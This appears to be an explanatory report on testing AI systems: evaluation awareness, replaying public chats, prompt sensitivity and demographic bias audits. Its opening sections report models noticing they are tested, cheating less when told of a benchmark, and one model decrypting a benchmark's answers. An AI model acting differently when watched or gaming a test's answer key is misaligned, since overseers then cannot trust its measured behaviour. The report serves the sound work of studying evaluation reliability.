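Replayed conversations were far closer to real use on every measure. The classifier labelled nearly all the written tests correctly, but OpenAI had asked it directly whether they were tests, and it relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. This shows that a model can recognise the tests when prompted, but not that GPT-5.2 was thinking about being tested while it answered. GPT-5.2 explicitly said it was being tested much less often, which suggests that it often wasn't thinking about it, or at least didn't write it down.

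Newer models may consider far more often whether they are being evaluated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release to see how easily developers could monitor them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one such test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That figure counts runs in which the model considered the possibility, whether or not it concluded that it was being evaluated. It also comes from a single test of one model, so it doesn't show how often the model considers this in ordinary use.

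Anthropic also checks whether a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. An investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the activity links awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of audit conversations, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without one, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the test results up or down.

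*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares AI agents' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they think they are being tested. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured had a large effect, whose direction depended on whether the description was correct. A model's beliefs about the purpose of a test may therefore affect its behaviour more than whether it recognises the test.

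An informal experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), in which models had the chance to cheat on a task, supports this. Adding one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% of runs to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The post describes the work as very tentative, and these figures come from a single task.

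Accuracy tests can also fail when a model recognizes them. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, and Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Those answers would be correct but wouldn't show how well the model searches.

### Replaying public conversations

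Outside testers can rarely see a developer's private chat data, but they can replay public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried this with WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Sheahan and Carroll work at OpenAI, so they could compare the results with the company's private data.

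They took about 100,000 of the conversations, had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply, and graded the replies for 19 kinds of fault. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimated rate of a fault was typically within about a factor of three of the real rate. In the main study's comparison, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would show a fault less often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

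An outsider could use this to tell a common fault from a rare one, but not to check a claim that a fault is a third less common in a new model. Individual estimates can also be much further off. Sheahan and Carroll needed a range extending by a factor of about 11 in either direction to cover 95% of them.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar faults rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 times. The main study, with fewer models, found a rise from 2.5 to 3.1 times that could have been chance. The effect was much larger for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. This makes sense, because a confident reply looks the same whether or not the model had doubts. (What else auditors gain from seeing inside a model is a matter for the section on access.)

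WildChat did worst on the six faults that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, with errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. This seems inconsistent with the average of 3.6 times for a group of eight faults that includes all six, so the two figures must use different kinds of average. The 37 probably reflects a few very large errors. The six include all five faults in the table above, so public chats are a poor guide to the faults that matter most for accuracy.

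The likely reason is that few WildChat conversations involve agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Newer public data may help. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some of them from a public dataset called SWE-chat. Zhang didn't replay the sessions with new models, but testers could try replaying the public ones.

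Public conversations also let outsiders compare models from different companies, which no developer can do with its private data alone. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

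The agreement is surprising, since most WildChat conversations are mundane. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be measuring general quality, such as how often a model makes things up, in which case the ranking would be weak evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using the company's older o3 model as the judge barely changed the ranking, but a judge from another developer would have been a better check.

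## How sensitivity analysis works

A sensitivity analysis checks whether a system's answer changes under perturbations, which are changes to the input that should leave the correct answer the same. For example, a resident who types "im on 2900/mo w my son n mum, do i qualify" should get the same answer as one who writes a careful paragraph. Testers usually put each question to the system in only one form, so they can't tell whether that happens. They can also vary their own choices, such as the grader, because those affect the score too.

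### What to vary and how to measure the movement

Testers start by listing what could differ between the test and real use, or between one tester and another. The housing office's list might look like this:

| What could vary | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Can I get help with my rent?" instead of "Do I qualify for rent support?" |
| Typos | "qualfy" |
| Format | Household details in a list instead of a sentence |
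| Order of options | "No" before "Yes" in a multiple-choice question |
| Irrelevant details | A remark about the resident's cat |
| System instructions | "Be brief" added to the assistant's standing instructions |
| Random sampling | The same question asked again |
| Grader | A different model grader |
| Pass threshold | Three checklist items out of four instead of all four |

Suppose the assistant gets 920 of 1,000 questions right as written and 905 right after a program adds typos. The score drops by only 1.5 points, but 55 answers change: 35 from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. To estimate how many of these changes would have happened anyway, the office asks the original questions a second time and finds that 30 answers change between right and wrong without any typos. Typos therefore probably account for fewer than half of the 55 changes.

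A model's average accuracy can stay almost the same even when many of its answers change. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on 8,742 medical cases and had them answer without reasoning first. Reordering the answer options lowered the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, by just 0.2 points but changed its answer in 10.3% of cases. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the order hardly mattered.

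### Checking that the correct answer stays the same

If a perturbation changes the correct answer, a system that correctly changes its answer will look unreliable. For example, if a program that adds typos turns a family's income of $2,900 into $3,900, pushing it over the limit for rent support, the assistant should change its answer.

In *Brittlebench*, a study from Meta, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accept a perturbation only if it preserves the expected answer and all the information needed to reach it. They prevented their program from adding typos to equations, then checked the four riskiest changes: typos, missing small words such as "of", merged words and split words. For each change and benchmark, three experts compared 35 altered questions with the originals, and a GPT-5 judge compared 100. The judge agreed with the experts 94% of the time and found only five faults in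 2,400 questions. Those five changes had damaged something essential, for instance by splitting the phrase "greater than" or deleting a word that related two quantities.

A change that is harmless in one task may cause errors in another. On HumanEval, a programming test, the model Qwen-32B copied stray spaces from the question into its code, writing a variable name as "numbe r", and the code would not run. Word-level changes like this cut its score from 37% to less than 1%. The drop is partly due to the changes themselves, not just a weakness in the model, because the names in a program are part of its content.

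The housing office could protect numbers, dates and words such as "not" from automatic changes. It could then give caseworkers a sample of the altered questions without showing them the originals. If a caseworker's answer differs from the reference answer, the office should check whether the alteration caused the difference and, if it did, drop the question.

### Changing one thing or several together

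The simplest design changes one factor at a time and keeps everything else fixed. This shows which factor caused a drop, but it misses interactions, in which two changes together have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the office tests typos and a new instruction to be brief:

| | Usual instructions | "Be brief" added |
|---|---|---|
| Clean questions | 92% | 91% |
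| Questions with typos | 90% | 78% |

Typos alone lower the score by 2 points and the new instruction alone lowers it by 1, so a tester who tried them separately would expect to lose 3 points from both. The actual loss is 14 points, 11 of which come from the interaction. Perhaps the assistant normally repeats the resident's details before answering, which helps it catch misread words, and stops doing so when told to be brief. The office would discover the larger loss only by testing both changes together, as in the bottom right cell. Residents would face this combination if the office adopted the instruction.

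Romanou and colleagues tested whether perturbations interact by applying them in pairs to one small model, Qwen3-8B, on MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice test. Some pairs lowered accuracy by as much as 45%, far more than either change did alone, and the two changes rarely cancelled each other out. The order of the changes also mattered. These results come from one model and one benchmark, so the size of the effect may differ on others.

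Testing every combination of six factors with two settings each takes 64 versions of the test, compared with seven when changing one factor at a time. For 1,000 questions, the full set of combinations requires 64,000 responses. To reduce that number, testers can give each question a few combinations chosen at random, then estimate the effect of each factor and each pair of factors from all the results together.

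With fewer factors, testers can run every combination. *AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on health questions in two framings, one neutral and one mentioning a social media influencer. With 11 health topics and 20 runs of each combination, the study collected 1,320 responses. It measured their tone and style, not their accuracy. Responses on the same topic were so similar in tone that all 1,320 provided only as much information about tone as about 29 independent responses. Adding topics would therefore have helped more than adding runs.

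### Separating hard questions from brittle answers

A system may get some questions wrong because they are hard and others because of how someone worded them. Testers can separate these by asking each question in several wordings, scoring every answer 1 or 0, and splitting the variance of the scores:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question across its wordings

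Suppose the office tries four questions in four wordings each.

| Question | Correct answers | Share correct | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Average | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.094 |

When scores are 1 or 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share correct. Half of the 16 answers are correct, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance between questions is the average squared distance of each question's share correct from 0.50, which is (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0.25) / 4, or 0.156. The remaining 0.094 is the variance within questions. Brittleness is the within-question variance as a share of the total, so here it is 0.094 / 0.25, or 37.5%.

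A very accurate system can still have high brittleness. Suppose another assistant answers 100 questions, each asked in four wordings. It gets 96 questions right every time and the other four right in three of the four wordings. Its accuracy is 99%, but its brittleness is 76%, because its few mistakes depend mostly on wording. The first assistant has a much more serious wording problem, even though its brittleness is half as high. Testers should therefore report brittleness together with accuracy.

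The variance within a question also includes random variation. If the assistant's answers to the same wording vary, a tester who asks each wording only once will mistake this variation for sensitivity to wording. Asking each wording several times lets the tester measure the two separately.

### What Brittlebench found

Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used four groups of perturbations:

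- Word-level changes included typos, missing small words, extra spaces, and merged or split words.
- Padding put quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the question.
- Added context gave the model a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrases by GPT-4o changed the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both.

The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost from the most harmful change in each group, averaged across the six benchmarks.

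| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

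Word-level changes lowered every model's performance, and larger models were not much more robust. But the typo test gave each word a 50% chance of being altered, so ordinary typing mistakes would probably lower performance less.

The study's headline figure of about 21% was the largest loss, but it came from putting five quotation marks before and after each question, which few people would do. This cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 43.5% to 21.9%, which is lower than random guessing would give on questions with four options. Many of its replies were therefore probably not in the form that the scoring program required, which would be a real fault but a different one from not knowing the answer.

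Paraphrasing the questions hardly worsened any model's performance except GPT-5's. This is somewhat reassuring about the effect of wording, but GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer. Questions reworded by people could be harder to follow.

A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) in 63% of cases. This figure excludes the two commercial models. How much this matters to someone choosing a model from a leaderboard depends on the size of the change, which can be as small as two neighbours trading places. A swap like that would leave a Spearman correlation of 0.94 between the old and new rankings. The average correlation was 0.91 after adding spaces around punctuation, so the order barely moved, but it was 0.63 after adding line breaks.

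Brittleness was about half for most open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. It was also over half on MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues think this is because many models are now about equally capable on the material in these tests, so they differ mainly in how well they handle messy text.

Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once, so their brittleness scores include any random variation and are upper bounds. The scores also depend on the perturbations they chose, and a harsher set would have raised them. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and it scored only 74% on the unaltered questions, compared with 82% for the much smaller Qwen 32B. More reasoning would probably have improved GPT-5's score, but might not have made it much less sensitive. When they let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its average loss from three word-level changes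 fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

### Choosing the system's instructions

Developers often try several prompts and keep the one that scores best. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested how reliable that choice is. They wrote 20 prompts for each of two benchmarks and ran them with three small models on five random samples of questions. With 200 questions per sample, the prompt rankings were often similar, but the top-scoring prompt kept changing. For the model Qwen on MMLU, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.86, yet four different prompts came first across the five samples.

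Most of this instability was among prompts with similar average scores, so picking the wrong one may make little difference. The bigger risk is reporting the best prompt's score as the system's accuracy. If the housing office tries 20 prompts on the same 200 questions, the best result will probably be partly due to luck. The office should choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure the assistant's accuracy on another.

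Du, Liang and colleagues also tried choosing the prompt with the highest average score after subtracting a penalty for unstable scores. This raised Qwen's accuracy on new samples from 23% to 31% in one arithmetic test with 50 questions per sample. In most other tests it made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy.

Asking a model to explain its answers can also change them. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), a study using Spain's medical residency exam, three models were 4 to 5 points less accurate when they had to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each option, and Gemma-3-27B fell from 77% to 62%. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *CLEAR* that step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 10 to 13 points on three sets of medical questions. In Brittlebench, step-by-step reasoning slightly raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy. Testers therefore can't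 assume that asking for reasoning will improve accuracy or leave it unchanged.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. An AI model rewrote each of 12,000 instructions in ten ways, for example by adding typos, irrelevant background or vague wording. A second model answered the originals and rewrites, 132,000 in all, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores also had more stable scores, and the relationship explained 70% of the variation. Part of this relationship, which Xie and colleagues call a scaling law, results from capping scores at 100, because 11 scores that average 95 can't vary as much as 11 that average 60. Some rewrites were also meant to be ambiguous, so a different answer may have been reasonable.

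### Changing the grader or the pass threshold

Testers can vary the grading without running the system again. They save the responses, grade them a second time with another grader, and compare the results. Because the responses are the same, any difference in the results comes from the grading.

The choice of grader matters more for some tasks than for others. The three graders in the news audit differed by less than a point on overall accuracy, but they had short reference answers to compare with. Explanations are harder to judge. In the Spanish exam study, the AI judge rejected three models' reasoning about one option even though a physician had given the same reason. If scores differ by several points between graders, testers should have people check the disputed responses before comparing systems.

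The pass threshold can affect the score more than any rewording. In the earlier example of a four-item checklist, 81.5% of the housing assistant's replies met every item. If three items were enough, 98.6% would pass, so the office could raise the score by 17 points without changing any replies.

A different threshold can also change which system scores higher. Suppose 85% of assistant A's replies meet all four items, 5% meet three and 10% meet fewer. For assistant B, the figures are 80%, 19% and 1%. A leads by 5 points if a reply must meet all four items, but B leads by 9 if three are enough. The office should therefore choose the threshold before seeing the results, and report the results for the other thresholds too. If the fourth item is the 30-day deadline, a reply that misses it should probably fail even if it meets the other three.

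Some systems refer a case to a person when their confidence falls below a threshold. Du, Zhao and colleagues illustrate how the referral can depend on the way the system calculates confidence. In their invented case of appendicitis, a model that chooses among four diagnoses gives the correct one a probability of 0.82. When asked about each diagnosis separately, it gives 0.84 to the correct one and 0.02 to each of the other three. Dividing 0.84 by the total of 0.90 gives a confidence of 0.93. With a cutoff of 0.9, the system would refer the case to a doctor under the first method and answer under the second.

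### Non-clinical changes to patients' messages

In medicine, a change of tone or layout could affect whether a patient gets care. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested this with 208 patient questions, some from invented cancer cases and others from a Reddit forum. They made nine changes that should not affect the medical advice. Seven concerned style or layout, including uncertain or colourful language, exclamation marks, typos and extra spaces. (The other two changed or removed the patient's gender, and identity changes are a subject for the next section.)

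Four models answered each message three times. A smaller model then recorded whether each response told the patient to manage the problem at home, to see a clinician, or to get a test or other resource. Gourabathina and colleagues measured how often this advice changed after a perturbation, then subtracted how often it changed between repeated runs of the original message.

All nine changes made the advice about managing at home less stable, by 5 to 13 points more than repetition alone. Colourful language had the largest effect, but an AI model had rewritten those messages and made them longer, so it may also have altered their medical content. A simple program made the typos, exclamation marks, spaces and changes of case, so altered medical content can't explain why those changes moved the advice by 5 to 7 points.

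The direction of the changes matters more. Among patients whom clinicians would have told to seek care, wrong advice to stay at home became about 4 percentage points more common on average. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so a tester who measured only overall accuracy would have missed the problem. In a separate test of diagnosis with 1,333 cases, the perturbations lowered accuracy by about 7%.

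In Gourabathina and colleagues' diagnosis results, accuracy fell by 7.6% in conversations of several turns and by 7.5% when the model read the same cases as written summaries. These results don't really support their conclusion that conversation makes models more sensitive. The contrast with the patient questions more likely comes from the different task.

All four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now old, so the sizes of these effects may differ in current models. It would also help to know how much the same changes affect clinicians. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how clinicians and models respond to cases with altered gender, style and format.

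### Removing the correct option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice, because removing the best treatment can leave a second-best one that is still defensible.

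| Model | Original | Correct option replaced | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The two models built for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. Bedi and colleagues see the drops as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning about the patient. That may be part of the explanation, but the altered questions are also harder. A model can answer the original question by picking the most plausible option, but to answer the altered one it has to be confident that every other option is wrong. Models may also have learned from exams that "none of the above" is rarely correct.

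Later studies found the same weakness in some newer models. Guo and colleagues tested 17 models, including GPT-5.2, on difficult real cases from a medical journal. When "None of the above" replaced the correct diagnosis, GPT-5.2 chose it only about half the time. It chose "I don't know" in 25% of cases when that was the replacement, and "I need assistance" in 20%. The other options were equally wrong each time, so the wording of the replacement affected how often the model chose it.

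Warning models about the problem does not remove it. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), the instructions allowed for questions with no valid option and set a penalty for choosing an invalid one. The models still chose an invalid option in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases, depending on the model.

Testers can also remove all the options, as in the news audit. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) did this with 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and average accuracy on medical questions fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The drop varies with the material. In *ROUNDS* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B lost 17 points on MedQA but 54 on a skin disease dataset. Some of these losses may come from questions that need their options, such as "Which of the following is true?", or from graders that reject a correct answer because its wording is unfamiliar. Even so, testing without options is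 closer to real use, because patients don't supply a list of possible answers when they ask for advice.

### Stable but wrong answers

If the housing assistant has misread the 30-day deadline, it may give the same wrong date however a resident words the question. A question that the assistant always gets wrong adds nothing to the within-question variance in the variance split. An assistant that told every resident "you don't qualify" would have a brittleness of zero, even though it would wrongly turn away every resident who does qualify.

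Xie and colleagues label one group of the 12,000 instructions in their study "Consistent Mediocrity" because both its variation and its scores were below average. Du, Zhao and colleagues found a more striking case in Jev-1.14, a model that scores possible answers instead of writing text. Across their 15 medical datasets, changing the format of the questions affected its accuracy less than any other model's. Yet on one of those datasets, which uses numerical measurements, neither version of Jev they tested got more than 28% right, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 53.5%.

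## Measuring differences in treatment between groups of people

Testers can check whether a system treats groups of people differently by comparing its results for real members of each group, which shows how each group fares. To help determine whether identity caused a difference, they can also use a counterfactual swap, which means giving the system the same case twice with only the person's identity details changed.

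### Outcomes and error rates

The simplest group comparisons use only outcomes. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes. The impact ratio is one group's rate divided by the rate of the most favoured group. Testers who have reference answers can also compare error rates, preferably counting people wrongly turned away separately from people wrongly encouraged.

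These are the figures for the housing assistant's 1,000 test questions:

| | Fluent writers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| Told that they qualify | 50% | 32% |
| Qualified but wrongly turned away | 4% | 42% |
| Unqualified but wrongly encouraged | 4% | 6% |

The parity gap is 18 points and the impact ratio is 0.64. Half of each group truly qualified, so the gap in outcomes comes entirely from the assistant's errors. All the measures show the same group being treated worse.

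A common benchmark for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which flags a ratio of 0.8 or lower as particularly concerning (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, 2024). The rule is easy to apply but ignores chance variation. If an employer's software selected 26% of applicants from each of two groups in the long run, a sample of 200 people per group would still produce a ratio below 0.8 nearly one time in five.

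The ratio and the gap can also give very different impressions of the same results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a field experiment in which employers called back about 9.7% of fictional applicants with distinctively White names and 6.5% of those with distinctively Black names. The gap is only 3.2 percentage points, but the ratio is 0.67. If the employers had called back 56% and 52.8%, the gap would have been the same, but the ratio would have been 0.94. Testers should report both rates so readers can work out either measure.

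### When the groups differ in the underlying facts

The measures start to conflict when one group really does qualify more often than the other. Suppose 100 households in the north of the city and 100 in the south ask about rent support, and 60 of the northern households qualify but only 40 of the southern ones. Here is how three different assistants would score:

| Assistant | Told that they qualify (north, south) | Impact ratio | Errors |
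|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 60, 40 | 0.67 | None |
| Equal outcomes | 50, 50 | 1.00 | Turns away 10 qualified northern households and encourages 10 unqualified southern ones |
| Equal error rates | 58, 42 | 0.72 | Wrong about 10% of qualified and 10% of unqualified households in each area |

The assistant that is always right fails the four-fifths rule, and the one with a perfect impact ratio gives 20 households the wrong answer. Equal error rates don't ensure equal treatment either. In the north, 4 of the 58 households told they qualify do not (7%), compared with 6 of 42 in the south (14%), so a "yes" is less reliable for southern households. As long as the share of households that qualify differs between the areas and the assistant gives both wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers, it can't equalise both the error rates and the reliability of a "yes".

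Rent support has written rules and correct answers, so error rates are the best guide to whether the assistant treats people fairly. A low impact ratio is still a useful warning, because it gives the office a reason to find out whether the cause is the rules, the residents' circumstances or the assistant.

In hiring, there is usually no agreed list of who should have got the job, so testers often have only the outcomes. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district from 1 to 5, and found that which racial group seemed to have the advantage depended on the pass threshold. If only a 5 counted as a pass, women passed more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. If a 4 was enough, White applicants passed more often and the gender difference nearly disappeared.

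These ratios were also imprecise. About 80 of the applicants were Hispanic, and a 25% pass rate in a group that size has a margin of error of more than 9 points. Even a precise ratio would not have shown whether the model was biased or one group was better qualified.

### The same CVs under two sets of names

A counterfactual swap deals with that problem by keeping the qualifications the same. Suppose an employer runs the same 200 CVs through a screening system twice, first with names typical of one group and then with names typical of another. The system selects 60 CVs (30%) under the first names and 44 (22%) under the second. The impact ratio is 0.22 / 0.30, or 0.73.

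If the employer treats these as two separate samples of 200 people, the difference could be chance. The pooled selection rate is 104 / 400, or 26%, and the usual test gives:

z = (0.30 − 0.22) / √(0.26 × 0.74 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 1.8

This is just short of 1.96, the conventional threshold for significance. But the test ignores the fact that the CVs were the same both times. Matching them up gives this table:

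| | Selected under second names | Rejected under second names |
|---|---|---|
| **Selected under first names** | 40 | 20 |
| **Rejected under first names** | 4 | 136 |

The names made no difference to 176 of the CVs, which were strong enough or weak enough to get the same decision twice. The evidence is in the other 24. If the system had no preference, about 12 of them should have gone each way, but 20 favoured the first names and 4 the second. McNemar's test compares these two counts:

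(20 − 4)² / (20 + 4) = 256 / 24 ≈ 10.7

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Gao and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which would give 9.4 here. With either version, chance alone would produce a split this uneven only once or twice in 1,000 tries.

Most of the variation in who gets selected comes from differences between the CVs, and a paired test removes that variation. The estimated difference is 8 points with or without pairing, but pairing reduces the margin of error from about 8.6 points to 4.7.

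### Ruling out the effect of any change

When a test changes the name in a case, the system may change its decision because of the new name or because any edit can change a close decision. Its decision may even change when the input stays the same. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented patient cases through a clinical AI agent ten times each without altering anything. The agent's decisions differed in 8.7% of the comparisons between runs. The rate was 17.9% for the decision on whether to advise caution with controlled drugs, for which the agent had no explicit criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

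Many bias studies report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision changed after the swap. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this is hard to interpret. For a yes-or-no decision on a single case:

expected flip rate = average flip rate with no change + (effect of identity)²

If changing the names lowered every CV's probability of a "yes" by 8 percentage points, the flip rate would rise by only 0.08², or 0.64 points. Random flips could therefore hide a fairly large bias. The direction of the flips is much more informative, because random flips should go both ways about equally often.

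The employer could check this by replacing the first set of names with other names typical of the same group. If this neutral change flipped 22 decisions, 12 in one direction and 10 in the other, its flip rate would be 11%. That is almost as high as the 12% for the real swap, so the flip rate would be weak evidence of bias. But the neutral flips would nearly cancel out, leaving a net change of 2 CVs, compared with 16 for the real swap. If the neutral change had also produced a net loss of 16 places, the employer should suspect a cause other than group identity, such as a fault in how its program inserts names.

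*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, includes a control of this kind. It replaces "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", another name typical of Black women, and separately changes Keisha's gender without changing the name. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) uses a neutral word instead. In one task, inserting "Black" raised five models' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by 0.102. Inserting "White" raised it by 0.025, and inserting "standing" in the same place lowered it by 0.008, so adding a word doesn't by itself explain the effect of "Black".

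In other cases, a neutral change to a question alters the answer almost as often as a change to the person's group. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead reworded one sentence of each question, the model changed its answer to 14.1%. They also retested gender changes from the MedPerturb dataset on two Llama models and could not distinguish their effect from that of rewording.

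The rewording used for comparison has to change about as much text as the swap does. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as they increased the share of reworded text from 5% to 60%. A tester who compared changing one name with rewording half the CV would therefore make the name appear to have little effect.

Yang and colleagues' method can still find bias. When they changed biographies from male to female, Qwen3-32B became less likely to identify the person as a professor and more likely to choose nurse. The shift was consistent but changed few final answers, only 0.7 percentage points more than rewording did. Their medical results are weaker evidence of no bias, because the MedPerturb test used just 100 cases and rewording can accidentally change a case's meaning, which raises the baseline rate of changed answers.

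### What swaps have found in hiring

After their group comparison, Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each real application, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, and had eight models rate them. The models generally rated women somewhat higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates somewhat higher than White ones. A later version of the work covered 11 models. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes the differences as often just a few percentage points.

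Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, on 24,024 pairs of fictional candidates for real entry-level jobs. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, selected only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, although the two smallest of these gaps could be due to chance, given the number of models tested. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

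The claim that bias reversed after 2023 depends on a single older model. The gaps in the newer models are better established because each was measured across thousands of pairs. But Gao and colleagues don't describe a comparison that changed the name without changing the race it suggests, so some of the effect could come from other features of the names.

These tests gave the models little information about the employer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that adding it can greatly change the results. In simple résumé tests with instructions not to discriminate, they found almost no bias. They then kept those instructions but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black candidates over White ones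 by 6 to 9 points when the company was Meta. The gap for a smaller model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but the gap remained when they removed it. Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it returned when the instructions also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or gender was changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either as a factor.

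More recent models may behave differently. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and emergency triage. The models rated applications one at a time, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four applications together. In the 36 planned comparisons between groups, about two differences would be significant at the 5% level by chance, so Vohra and Ravikiran corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, none remained significant.

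The hiring test had enough data for a precise estimate. The models shortlisted 56% of candidates overall, and the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of less than half a point. The ranking results for lending and triage were less precise and could conceal small differences. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by at least about as much as the largest demographic effect, so an employer that always lists candidates alphabetically might introduce unfairness unrelated to race.

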